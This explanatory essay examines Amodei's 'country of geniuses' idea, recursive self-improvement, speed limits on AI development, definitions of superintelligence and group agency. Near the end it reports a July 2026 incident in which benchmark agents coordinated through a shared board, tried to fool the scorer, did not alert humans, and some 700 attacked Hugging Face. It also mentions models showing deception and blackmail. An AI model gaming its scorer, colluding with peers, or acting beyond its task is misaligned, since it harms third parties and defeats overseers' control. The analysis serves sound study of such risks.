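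Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points. In the historical data, research effort and efficiency both grew about threefold a year, so to maintain that pace, each 4.5-point gain must also double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

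Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. Even if Anthropic's staff were right about the fourfold gain, and AI had added nothing before that release, the gain would come to 9% per point. The 4.5 points would then raise research effort by a little under half instead of doubling it. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of METR's range, would come to about 4% per point.

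The paper's conclusion that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration seems right, but the margin is uncertain. The paper also cites an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9%. The 9% is also an average over more than a year, and the effect of each point has probably been rising. METR (2026), a note on the paper, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

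People might also not notice when the threshold was crossed. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a number, similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, that compares the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. This can begin before progress looks any faster, just as an epidemic can start with a handful of cases. Fast progress can also have other causes, such as more chips.

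Some researchers doubt that anything unusual is happening. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology says the big AI companies are all boarding a "hype train". Another critic in the article says that AI writing more code shows that the technology is helpful, and sees no cause for concern.

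Forecasts also vary, partly because they cover different events. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips, would triple by 2029. Forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. All of them could be right, because such a system might be too expensive or have too few chips to triple that growth.

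### From a footnote to a speed limit

Amodei put much more emphasis on self-improvement in 2026 than in 2024, when he discussed it in a footnote. In January 2026 he wrote that the feedback loop was speeding up each month, and that AI might be only one to two years from building the next generation on its own. In September he made self-improvement one of his two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry and that companies should pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

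The September essay is compatible with his footnote, because AI could improve very quickly without curing diseases much sooner, and the essay is mainly about whether people can understand and control the systems. But his claim that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding of no sustained doubling in the pace of progress, unless he means a speedup of less than twofold or one too recent to count as sustained.

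Amodei published a sequel on 30 November (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), he called full recursive self-improvement, with no human involvement, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He thought AI could not yet do it but might be able to in the near future.

Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he proposed a law requiring companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the next generation. A regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version itself, with an exception for safety and security research. It also delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar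 el ritmo* reports that he compared the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

If each generation had to help build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most four generations a year, however fast the models worked. A 14-day wait would allow 26, so Anthropic's trial would barely slow a population that was already improving itself rapidly. Neither wait limits how much better each generation can be, and a company could keep using its previous model while it waited.

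Enforcement may be difficult. In September, Amodei offered the SALT agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as a model for a speed limit. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* objects that satellites could count missiles, but a datacenter where a model is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. A waiting period should be easier to check than a rate of improvement, because an inspector inside the company could see when training ended and what the model did next. Amodei wants independent evaluators to have the same access as employees, but Zvi Mowshowitz writes that companies have not fully given them that access.

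OpenAI has suggested a direct measure of pace. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI published how its models' perplexity in the first stage of training had improved over time, and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Tracking it would show how quickly that stage of training was improving, but could miss gains from later training or from letting models reason for longer.

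Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects that the plan depends on officials whom nobody has made trustworthy, and that the rules would favour companies that can afford large legal teams. A limit that covered only some companies would leave the others free to continue. A Google executive said in September that Google was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. If governments enforced a limit, the population might stay near expert level for longer because people had chosen to keep it there, which is the assumption the LessWrong commenter asked Amodei to state in 2024.

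## One greater mind or a population of experts

Even if a speed limit held the population near expert level, some people would already call it superintelligent. This use of the word is fairly new. Superintelligence used to mean one mind that thought better than any person could, whereas Amodei describes a huge number of minds, each somewhat better than the best people. The two are equivalent only if having more minds can make up for each one being less able.

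### From one mind to three forms

The statistician I. J. Good described the single mind in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of "any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

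Good compared his machine with one person, and at first the philosopher Nick Bostrom did too. His *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) set a higher standard, that the machine far surpass "biological humanity as a whole". A machine could be a better physicist than anyone alive and still discover less in a year than all the world's physicists together. It would meet Good's standard for physics but not Muehlhauser and Salamon's.

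In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms:

- A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, but much faster. By "much" he meant several orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. Its overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system.
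- A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a qualitative sense.

The last form is the hardest to picture, and Bostrom explained it by comparing people with other animals. More time alone would not enable a chimpanzee to learn algebra. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on the book, compares the forms to a baker improving by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. The notes add that working as a collective may be more a way to get speed or better results than a separate kind of intelligence.

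Amodei's definition includes some of each form:

| Form | What Bostrom requires | What Amodei describes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Vastly smarter than a human mind | Smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields |
| Speed | Several orders of magnitude faster | 10 to 100 times faster |
| Collective | Vastly better than any current system across many general domains | Millions of instances that can work together |

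The country of geniuses does not clearly meet Bostrom's standard for superintelligence in either quality or speed. A model could be smarter than a Nobel laureate without being vastly smarter than people. A hundredfold speedup barely counts as several orders of magnitude, and at 33 tokens a second, an instance thinks only about four times as fast as a person. If the country is a superintelligence, it is probably because of what the instances can do together.

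*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), allows a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances, so it doesn't have to separate individuals from groups. It defines the standard by performance. A superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated human experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and should take at most about a tenth of the time.

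This is close to what one cluster could run. The earlier example cluster could run about 63,000 instances at ten times the speed of human thought, before allowing for long contexts and wasted work. By headcount and speed alone, it could meet the standard. It is uncertain whether 63,000 instances would be as good as 63,000 well-coordinated experts.

### Earlier populations

Bostrom imagined something like a country of geniuses. He described a planet, MegaEarth, with our communications technology and a million times our population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once. Bostrom thought its civilisation would be a collective superintelligence. But MegaEarth's geniuses, unlike those in the datacenter, think at ordinary speed, differ from one another, and have quadrillions of other people to support them.

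In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagines a population of emulations, or ems, which are human brains scanned in enough detail to run as software. Most are copies descended from a few hundred of the most productive people, and a typical em runs about a thousand times as fast as a human brain. Ems compete for work and earn little more than the cost of their hardware. They are no wiser than the people they came from and keep their memories and motives. Amodei's instances start out more capable, have no human past, and do not have to earn a living.

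In 2008, Hanson debated the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought one AI project might improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Hanson expected improvements to spread among many systems that traded with one another. A country of geniuses has features of both scenarios, since it contains millions of workers but one company trains them all, and a better model would improve every one of them at once.

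In 2019, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed Comprehensive AI Services, a model with no general-purpose workers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as superintelligent ability that comes from coordinating many separate services. Each service does a limited task, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Together they might do everything Amodei's geniuses do, but no single service could take on whatever work came up, as an employee can.

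Holden Karnofsky's 2022 essay estimated that a developer could run several hundred million copies, and used the number to argue that AI systems no smarter than people could defeat humanity if enough of them shared that aim. This argument doesn't require superintelligence in Good's sense or copies that work together better than people do, so it could hold even if the case for a collective superintelligence failed.

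### Intelligence in the network

Tomašev and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have recently proposed that general intelligence will first appear in a group of AI agents. In their "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, no single agent is generally intelligent, but the agents pass each task to whichever of them does it best. For example, four agents could together write a financial report that none could write alone: one finds company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs the analysis, and a fourth directs the others and writes the summary.

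Tomašev and colleagues give cost as their main reason. The most capable model is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses will often choose a cheaper one that is good enough, and many specialised agents will find customers. They describe the result as "a state of affairs" rather than an entity, and it may not arrive on a clear date. They suggest looking for a network that routinely solves problems that none of its members could solve alone, over a wide enough range to count as general intelligence.

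Such a network could also improve suddenly when someone introduces a better way to divide up tasks. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026), a mathematical model of when agents start to act as a coordinated whole, implies something similar. An operator can cause this shift by improving communication or the routing of tasks, without altering any agent, so tests of individual agents would not detect it. In a country of geniuses, Anthropic or OpenAI could likewise test one instance thoroughly and learn little about what 100,000 of them could do.

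But patchwork AGI is in other ways the opposite of Amodei's picture. Its members are narrow and varied and may have many owners, while his are general, nearly identical and owned by one company. Events since December 2025 have made his version look more likely to come first. Tomašev and colleagues based their argument partly on the weakness of individual models, most of which could then manage only software tasks of less than three hours. A few months later, one model could manage tasks of at least 16 hours. The large programming projects of 2026 also used many instances of general models rather than collections of narrow ones. But the argument from cost still holds for everyday work.

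In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the idea of a single mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong", because intelligence has always been social. Language let each generation build on what the previous one knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan beyond any member's lifetime. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. They write that the system was functionally more intelligent than he was.

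They also report that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained to reason at length, work through hard problems in something like a debate, with questions and corrections from different points of view. Nobody had trained the models to reason this way, and encouraging it made them more accurate.

The historical argument shows that better organisation can achieve a great deal with the same brains. It can't show that better brains would achieve less, because human brains have hardly changed since the invention of writing. The evidence from models also supports both sides. If arguing helps, a group of instances may reason better than one. But if one instance can argue usefully with itself, it already has some of the benefit of a group, and adding more instances may help less.

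### The argument in steps

The case for calling a country of geniuses a superintelligence has four premises and a conclusion:

1. One instance matches a top human expert in most fields.
2. Once the model exists, another instance costs only computing power.
3. Large groups of experts can do things that no individual expert can.
4. Organised instances keep enough of this advantage.
5. So the population outperforms any existing organisation across many fields.

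There is strong evidence that instances can perform at expert level on mathematics problems that someone else has set, but much weaker evidence that they can do so in jobs that last weeks. The premise about cost largely follows from how software works, because a company can copy a trained model as soon as it has free chips, while a human expert takes some 25 years to raise and educate. However, the first expert-level models may need many chips per instance.

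The premises about groups need more care, partly because organisations are already large groups of experts. A population that only matched them would not be a superintelligence. To be one, its instances must also be faster, more numerous or better organised than the people in those organisations.

### What groups add

Large groups can do things that no individual could. In 2015 two teams at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, published a joint estimate of the Higgs boson's mass in a paper with 5,154 authors. No physicist could have built the detectors, run them and analysed the data alone, even in several lifetimes.

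But some of the reasons people need large groups apply less to AI. One person has time for only so much work, and an instance that works ten times as fast around the clock can do much more in the same period. People also specialise because nobody can learn both particle physics and superconducting magnets to the highest level in one career, whereas a model that met Amodei's definition would know both. One instance may therefore already have much of what a person gets from joining a laboratory. If so, adding colleagues will help an instance less than it helps a person. This hardly weakens the case for the whole population, because the benefit is smaller only to the extent that each instance can already do more by itself.

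A commenter in *Superintelligence 5* doubts that having more geniuses leads to more discoveries, even when the geniuses are human. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton. From four lists of important advances, the commenter calculated that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists apparently rose by about the same factor, so the total number of advances hardly changed. On this view, science is limited by how much new work other scientists can notice and use.

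Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easier discoveries. One, who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said the first prize-winning experiments were fairly simple. A few years later, a publishable experiment meant stacking several flawless layers and wiring them up without damaging any. The same commenter asked whether science would keep its present pace with only as many scientists as it had in the 1700s. It surely would not, so the extra scientists must be contributing something. Lists of great advances are also a poor measure of output, since a historian can always name a few highlights for each generation, no matter how much other work it produced.

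The point about attention is better, and it would apply to AI too. Suppose a million instances each write one ten-page report a day. An instance that spends the whole day reading, at two seconds a page, can get through about 4,300 reports, or 0.4% of the day's output. A human expert who reads for eight hours at two minutes a page can get through 24. AI instances could therefore read far more than human experts but still only a small fraction of the reports, so the population would still need some way to decide which ones deserve attention.

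### How much of the advantage instances must keep

Instances do not have to cooperate as well as people for the argument to work, because there can be so many of them. A million instances that think at human speed around the clock supply about 440 times as many hours as an organisation of 10,000 experts. If duplication reduces the benefit of extra researchers as economists' models suggest, with λ between 0.4 and 0.8, the instances would do between 11 and 130 times as much research as the organisation. Even at the low end, they could lose 90% of their output through worse coordination and still match it.

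This is a rough guide, since those estimates of λ come from whole fields and not from single organisations. It also assumes that the lost effort is merely wasted, but a million instances that all make the same mistake can agree on a wrong answer.

Genewein and colleagues think human groups gain from working in parallel, which gets around the limits of one person's time and attention, and from specialisation, which makes the group more diverse. Copies of a model can work in parallel immediately, but Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group of them can become more intelligent than its members when only their prompts and contexts differ. The evidence that different prompts hardly reduce models' shared errors is discouraging. It might work better to train one instance as a specialist and then copy it, which Genewein and colleagues regard as an advantage of digital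 minds. A population of 1,000 specialists with 1,000 copies each would be more like a human profession than a million copies of one generalist would be.

*Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine*, the other model of how groups form, suggests that a population might gain its advantages in stages. In the model, the number of roles agents can keep distinct depends on how well they read one another, so crude agents can sustain a coder and a reviewer but not a whole organisation. This roughly fits the experiments so far, in which people have had to design the more elaborate structures, but the model is too abstract to predict how large an organisation of real instances could become.

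Evans and colleagues expect institutions to solve much of the problem. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury do, whoever fills those roles, and they want similar roles for AI agents. This seems a better model for a million instances than a million colleagues who all know one another. Still, courts and companies developed their rules for people, and doing so took centuries.

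So the premise that instances keep enough of the advantage is quite plausible for projects that divide into parts someone can check, as in programming and much of mathematics. But Bostrom's definition requires vastly better performance across many very general domains, and for most of them there is little evidence either way. For example, nobody has yet tried using 100,000 agents to run a hospital system or negotiate a treaty.

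### A thousand minds or a thousand years

Suppose a company can have, for one year, either a thousand minds or one equally able mind that thinks a thousand times as fast. If it has a thousand unrelated tasks that would each take one of the slower minds a year, either choice works, since the fast mind can do the tasks one after another.

For a single large project, one fast mind is usually better than many minds at normal speed, because it also speeds up the steps that must be done in order. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one.

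According to the notes, a fast mind can do nearly anything that a comparable group can. The one exception is the group's variety of knowledge and approaches. A lone mind may spend 900 years on a bad idea that a colleague would have dismissed in a week. The notes' answer is that a fast mind could also try different approaches at different times, though it would have to notice that it was stuck.

For today's models the choice is less clear, because an instance cannot think for a thousand years without interruption. At the speed of human thought, it fills a context of a million tokens in about 33 hours. A thousand years of thinking would fill the context about 260,000 times, and each time the instance would have to continue from notes or summaries. A single fast instance would therefore have coordination problems of its own, like a line of scholars who each inherit their predecessor's papers.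 It could not ask its earlier self about anything missing from the notes.

### Whether numbers can replace a better mind

An old objection to the population picture is that no number of lesser minds equals a greater one. In 1993, Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. A million dogs seem no more likely to reach one. Bostrom similarly doubted that an office building full of hack writers could have produced the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Marcel Proust wrote largely alone.

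Computer science gives the objection some support. Many problems have too many possible solutions for a computer to search them all, however many processors it has. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails even in chess. Strong programs succeed by judging positions well enough to ignore most moves.

A million able people may be able to solve a problem even if none of them can hold the whole solution in mind. About 100 mathematicians wrote the tens of thousands of pages that prove the classification of finite simple groups, a famous theorem in algebra. They could do this because each part of the proof depends only on the stated results of other parts. A mathematician can use a result without having its proof in mind, just as an engineer can fit a jet engine to a wing without knowing how to make the turbine blades.

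The difficulty comes when the parts make sense only together. Suppose a field contains 10,000 relevant facts, each expert can keep 100 of them in mind, and the solution appears only when certain facts meet in the same mind. Nobody knows in advance which facts these are, so the experts have to cover every combination. If j facts must meet, this takes at least about

(10,000 / 100)^j

experts. A better mind that could hold 1,000 facts would need far fewer colleagues:

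| Facts that must meet in one mind | Experts needed if each holds 100 facts | Experts needed if each holds 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 million | 1,000 |
| 4 | 100 million | 10,000 |
| 5 | 10 billion | 100,000 |

A million ordinary experts are enough to find any connection between two or three facts. Amodei mostly hopes for connections of this kind in biology, where many discoveries may come from combining existing results. Connecting five facts would take 10 billion ordinary experts or 100,000 better minds. If a discovery requires combining more than 100 facts at once, no number of ordinary experts is enough.

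The example is too pessimistic in one respect. People invent concepts that each combine many facts, so a student today can use ideas that would have overwhelmed the best mathematicians of 1600. A large population has more chances to invent such concepts, and every member can then use them. But inventing a good concept may require somebody to consider many facts at once.

A 1999 chess match gives some idea of what organisation can do. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after reading advice from several young experts. Kasparov won, but it took him 62 moves and four months, and he said he had never put so much effort into a game. The crowd did so well largely because it followed its best analysts, who also had computers. Having so many participants seems to have helped by turning up good ideas, which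 the crowd could use because most voters recognised a good idea when someone explained it. Adding participants would not help in the same way on a problem that none of them could understand.

### Each form could build the others

Bostrom accepted that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what he called direct reach, meaning the problems each can solve by itself. Quality superintelligence could directly solve some problems that the other two, in practice, could not. But he thought all three had the same indirect reach, because any of them could in time develop the technology to create the others. A population of experts might therefore design a greater mind to solve a problem that was beyond them.

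This is a good reply to the comparison with dogs, because people have already built machines that surpass them in particular fields. The programmers of the best chess engines could not beat Kasparov, let alone their own programs. They only needed to build a system that could improve, then test whether it had improved. Improvements in general intelligence are much harder to test than improvements in chess, so the example makes Bostrom's claim plausible but does not prove it. Even if the reply is right, the population cannot solve the problem until the better mind exists.

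How long that takes depends on how strongly AI research speeds itself up. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and identifies it as the key issue.

It is also unclear how much greater a mind could be. In his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith quotes a conjecture by the AI researcher François Chollet that intelligence is like the roundness of a ball. Once the ball is nearly round, making it rounder hardly matters. Chollet thinks smart people are close to the limit, though not quite at it. If he is right, Amodei's emphasis on speed and numbers makes sense, because minds could not get much better than those of smart people.

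*Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, a LessWrong discussion, criticises Amodei for leaving out minds vastly smarter than ours. It points to the large differences in ability between people and to the tight physical limits on human brains. This argument seems stronger than Chollet's metaphor. Two people whose brains have about the same size and energy use can differ enormously in mathematical ability, and it would be a coincidence if the best human brain were close to the best possible one. Computers can also use components millions of times faster than neurons, and they do not have to fit inside a skull. None of this shows how difficult the better mind would be to build, or how useful it would be outside mathematics.

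### Whether humanity already counts

If a population can be a superintelligence, humanity might already be one. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* quotes a 2010 essay in which Ramez Naam says that superhuman intelligences are "all around us" as groups of people who work together using software and shared records. These groups build aircraft and sequence genomes, which no one could do alone.

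Bostrom's definition rules this out by requiring performance far beyond that of any current cognitive system, including humanity. He acknowledged that this standard changes over time. Because the world's population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene (the ice ages), he thought present-day humanity could seem close to superintelligent by the standards of that time. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* likewise accepts companies as strong examples of collective intelligence but calls them superintelligent only in a limited sense.

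Bostrom's 1998 essay gave a different reason to exclude companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are worse than one person at many others, such as holding a conversation. *Superintelligence 5* makes a related point about speed. A shop employee can try to stop a thief as quickly as anyone else, but the company may need months to work out a better policy on theft. A country of geniuses would not have the first weakness, since anyone could talk to an instance. It could also hold its internal discussions much faster than a company, at least when it did not have to wait for people.

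UNESCO counted about 8.9 million full-time-equivalent researchers worldwide in 2018. If each works 2,000 hours a year, a million instances running around the clock at the speed of human thought would supply only about half as many hours. At ten times that speed, they would supply about five times as many hours as the human researchers. To vastly outstrip the whole of science, and not just its largest laboratories, a million instances would have to be considerably better than human researchers or much better organised.

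## What the word "country" assumes

A million instances could do more research than many countries do and still not be a country. Amodei's six properties do not include common interests or a government. They would fit at least four different things, which give different answers about who makes a decision and who pays for the damage:

| What the instances are | Who decides | Who answers for the result |
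|---|---|---|
| A population with its own interests | The instances, each for itself or through some government of their own | The instances or their government |
| A workforce | The owner, though instances use judgment in carrying out orders | The owner, as an employer does for its staff |
| One group agent | The organised whole, which may decide something few of its members favour | The group itself, along with whoever set it up and approved its actions |
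| A tool | Whoever uses it | The user if they misused it, the maker if it was faulty |

A group agent is a group organised so that it forms judgements and pursues aims as a unit, as a company or a court can.

The choice matters because governments deal with a foreign population through treaties, trade and threats. They deal with a workforce through its employer, and with a tool through safety standards.

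### The national security adviser

When Amodei asked readers in January 2026 to look at 50 million geniuses as a national security adviser would, he listed five worries. The instances are not the same kind of thing in all of them:

| Worry | What the adviser should ask | What the instances are |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | What does the country want, and could it dominate the world by force, cyberattacks or influence? | A population or a group agent |
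| Misuse for destruction | If its people follow instructions, could terrorists use some of them? | A workforce for hire |
| Misuse for seizing power | Could a dictator or rogue company that built the country use it to dominate everyone else? | A workforce or a tool |
| Economic disruption | Could it cause mass unemployment or concentrate wealth just by trading peacefully? | A population or a workforce |
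| Indirect effects | Could the new technology change the world fast enough to destabilise it? | Any of the four |

He thinks a competent official might call this the most serious threat to national security in a century.

Amodei admits that the analogy is imperfect, because the geniuses' motives could be anything from "completely pliant and obedient" to "strange and alien". This caveat covers most of the dispute. If the geniuses are completely obedient, whoever gives the orders makes the decisions, and the adviser needs to know who that is. When Amodei discusses terrorists, he calls the geniuses "a country of mercenaries", which already describes a workforce.

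Only the worry about autonomy depends on treating the AIs as a country. Amodei writes that the country would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world "if for some reason it chose to do so", and compares it to Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union. But his reasons for thinking this could happen are about models. Training is unpredictable, models have shown deception and blackmail, and a model might learn rebellion from science fiction or develop an unstable personality. Every instance could have such a flaw, but for the country to choose anything, the instances would also have to find one another, agree on an aim and divide up the work, which human countries do through governments.

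The economic worry also depends on whether the AIs are seen as a country or a workforce. A country that trades peacefully keeps what it earns, while a workforce earns money for its owner. Amodei's fear that wealth could become radically concentrated fits the workforce reading better.

The thought experiment also leaves out that a real datacenter is in an existing country, uses that country's electricity and belongs to a company. An adviser could easily find this out, and would then probably call the company before thinking about deterrence. When Amodei proposes remedies, he also treats the problem as one of regulating companies rather than dealing with a foreign power. In September he compared the outside evaluators he wants inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

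### When a group becomes an agent

Even without a government, the instances might form one group agent, and then it would make sense to ask what "the country" wants. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021), the philosopher Christian List builds on a 2011 book he wrote with Philip Pettit, also a philosopher. An agent, in this account, must have:

- states that represent how things are, which work like beliefs;
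- states that represent how it would like things to be, which work like desires or goals;
- a capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs.

Firms and robots can meet these conditions. List argues that if we cannot explain a group's behaviour without treating it as an agent, we have provisional grounds for thinking it is one. Acting together is not enough to make a group an agent. Workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on a public good share an aim but remain separate agents.

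Sharing parameters does not make a million instances a single agent either if they are answering separate customers. They may well have similar goals, but if a customer tells one that a meeting has moved to Tuesday, the others do not find out. To have beliefs as a group, they need a shared record or some procedure for settling what the group thinks.

A group that votes separately on each condition for a decision can reach a decision that no member agrees with. Suppose three instances will run a risky test only if it is likely to work, they have a backup, and nobody else is using the system. Each has seen different evidence and thinks a different condition fails, so none of them would run the test. But if they vote on each condition separately, each condition passes two to one, and the group goes ahead. List cites formal results of this kind as support for treating a group's agency as distinct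 from its members'. Three copies with identical contexts would usually agree, so the effect comes from differences in what they have seen.

The instances might not even have to intend to form a group. According to *Group Agency*, an overview of the debate, most scholars think a group agent needs a group intention, but List and Pettit allow that a group agent can exist without a joint intention in certain circumstances. If they are right, a company could perhaps organise its instances into a group agent without any of them deciding to join.

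### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026 some of OpenAI's agents organised themselves, which provides a real case for testing these conditions. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents at once on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills, and meant to keep each one isolated. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for others in a software system they all used.

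The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), by two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. The agents mostly hoped to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. (Words such as "hoped" and "believed" describe what the agents wrote in their reasoning.)

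The closest thing to a collective belief on the message board was the agents' view of the scorer. After reading the paper about the benchmark, agents concluded that the scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any that had cheated. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI used no such check, and the agents could already have got full marks. But they passed the mistake on to newcomers, and hundreds of agents spent days working around a problem that did not exist. Shared views could also change. When agents' systems kept resetting, an early theory about the cause lost support after other agents reported counterexamples.

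It is less clear that the board had goals. Most of its agents wanted a general way to fool the scorer, but they shared this aim because they had all started with the same kind of problem. Wijk and colleagues looked at 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while only 21 cited helping their peers or the collective. An agent could have several reasons, and an AI model classified them, but the investigators had no time to check its work in detail. Still, most of the agents seem to have been acting on similar needs of their own rather than on a goal set by the group.

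The agents did organise themselves, though. One with a large budget became a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. Agents named owners for shared systems and posted messages marked HOLD or VETO. One asked the board for permission to email a researcher about access to some data. Another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. When the owner of a shared file stopped responding, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and then took over. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically.

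These rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and then went ahead. Another reacted angrily when it found that something had changed its work despite a HOLD. The main coordinator did not lead the attack and seemed to lose interest when the attack produced nothing useful for its own project. The board seems to have had no procedure for making collective decisions.

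By List's conditions, some of the teams were probably group agents for a day or two. The board as a whole seems closer to joint action, because the individual agents' aims and the messages they read explain most of what it did. Only a small part of the population used the board, no more than 12% if at least 10,000 agents were running. Early on 12 July, many of its agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment, probably because some outside process ended their runs. Activity on the board then fell sharply, which suggests that it was easier to break up than most countries are.

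### How devoted they were

Amodei's September description of the swarm as a "fanatically devoted collective" is partly fair. Some agents ran experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn from the results. One wrote, "We should obey collective." No agent alerted a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it.

But many of the agents that sacrificed themselves had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that were near the end of their budgets, and many volunteers believed that the scorer would fail them anyway. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated before deciding that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another, which had devised one of the risky experiments, prepared to run it but cancelled minutes before finishing because the danger to its own score was too great. Fanatics do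 not usually weigh their own losses this way. At least one agent refused to join the attack, and another held back from actions that could have disrupted Hugging Face's systems.

Training, rather than devotion, may also explain the agents' behavior. One OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, and they may have taken messages on the board for instructions. If so, they behaved like a workforce following orders from the wrong source. The investigation did not test this explanation.

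Wijk and colleagues warn that the AI summaries they used may exaggerate how well the swarm's agents coordinated. They had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. About 5% of the agents in the incident were instances of that model.

However, Amodei's warning does not depend on fanaticism. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, most of them quickly, and about 95% of the agents involved were instances of a single research model. Copies that respond to the same temptation in the same way can do great damage without caring about one another. Amodei had made a similar point in January, writing that AI systems across the industry share training methods that may fail in a correlated way.

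### Who answers for the attack

Sometimes an organisation or a machine does something we would blame a person for, yet nobody seems fully responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. List uses Pettit's example of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found that the company was sloppy from top to bottom, but in the legal proceedings that followed, nobody was held responsible to an extent that matched the harm.

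One way to close the gap is to hold the agents themselves responsible. List requires that such agents can make moral judgements and respond to them, have the relevant information, and control their choices. OpenAI's agents could make the judgements. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. But they rarely acted on these doubts. One acknowledged the problem and continued anyway, giving the reason "task impossible, peers doing it". Penalties would also achieve little, since an instance has no assets and its run soon ends.

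That leaves people and companies. List thinks people can share responsibility for what an AI system does if they carried out the action, authorised it or designed the system. Nobody at OpenAI appears to have ordered the attack, and the agents had instructions to use only the intended method. Unlike the ferry company, the group that carried out the attack was made up of AI instances rather than people, so any human responsibility has to come from authorising the tests or designing the system.

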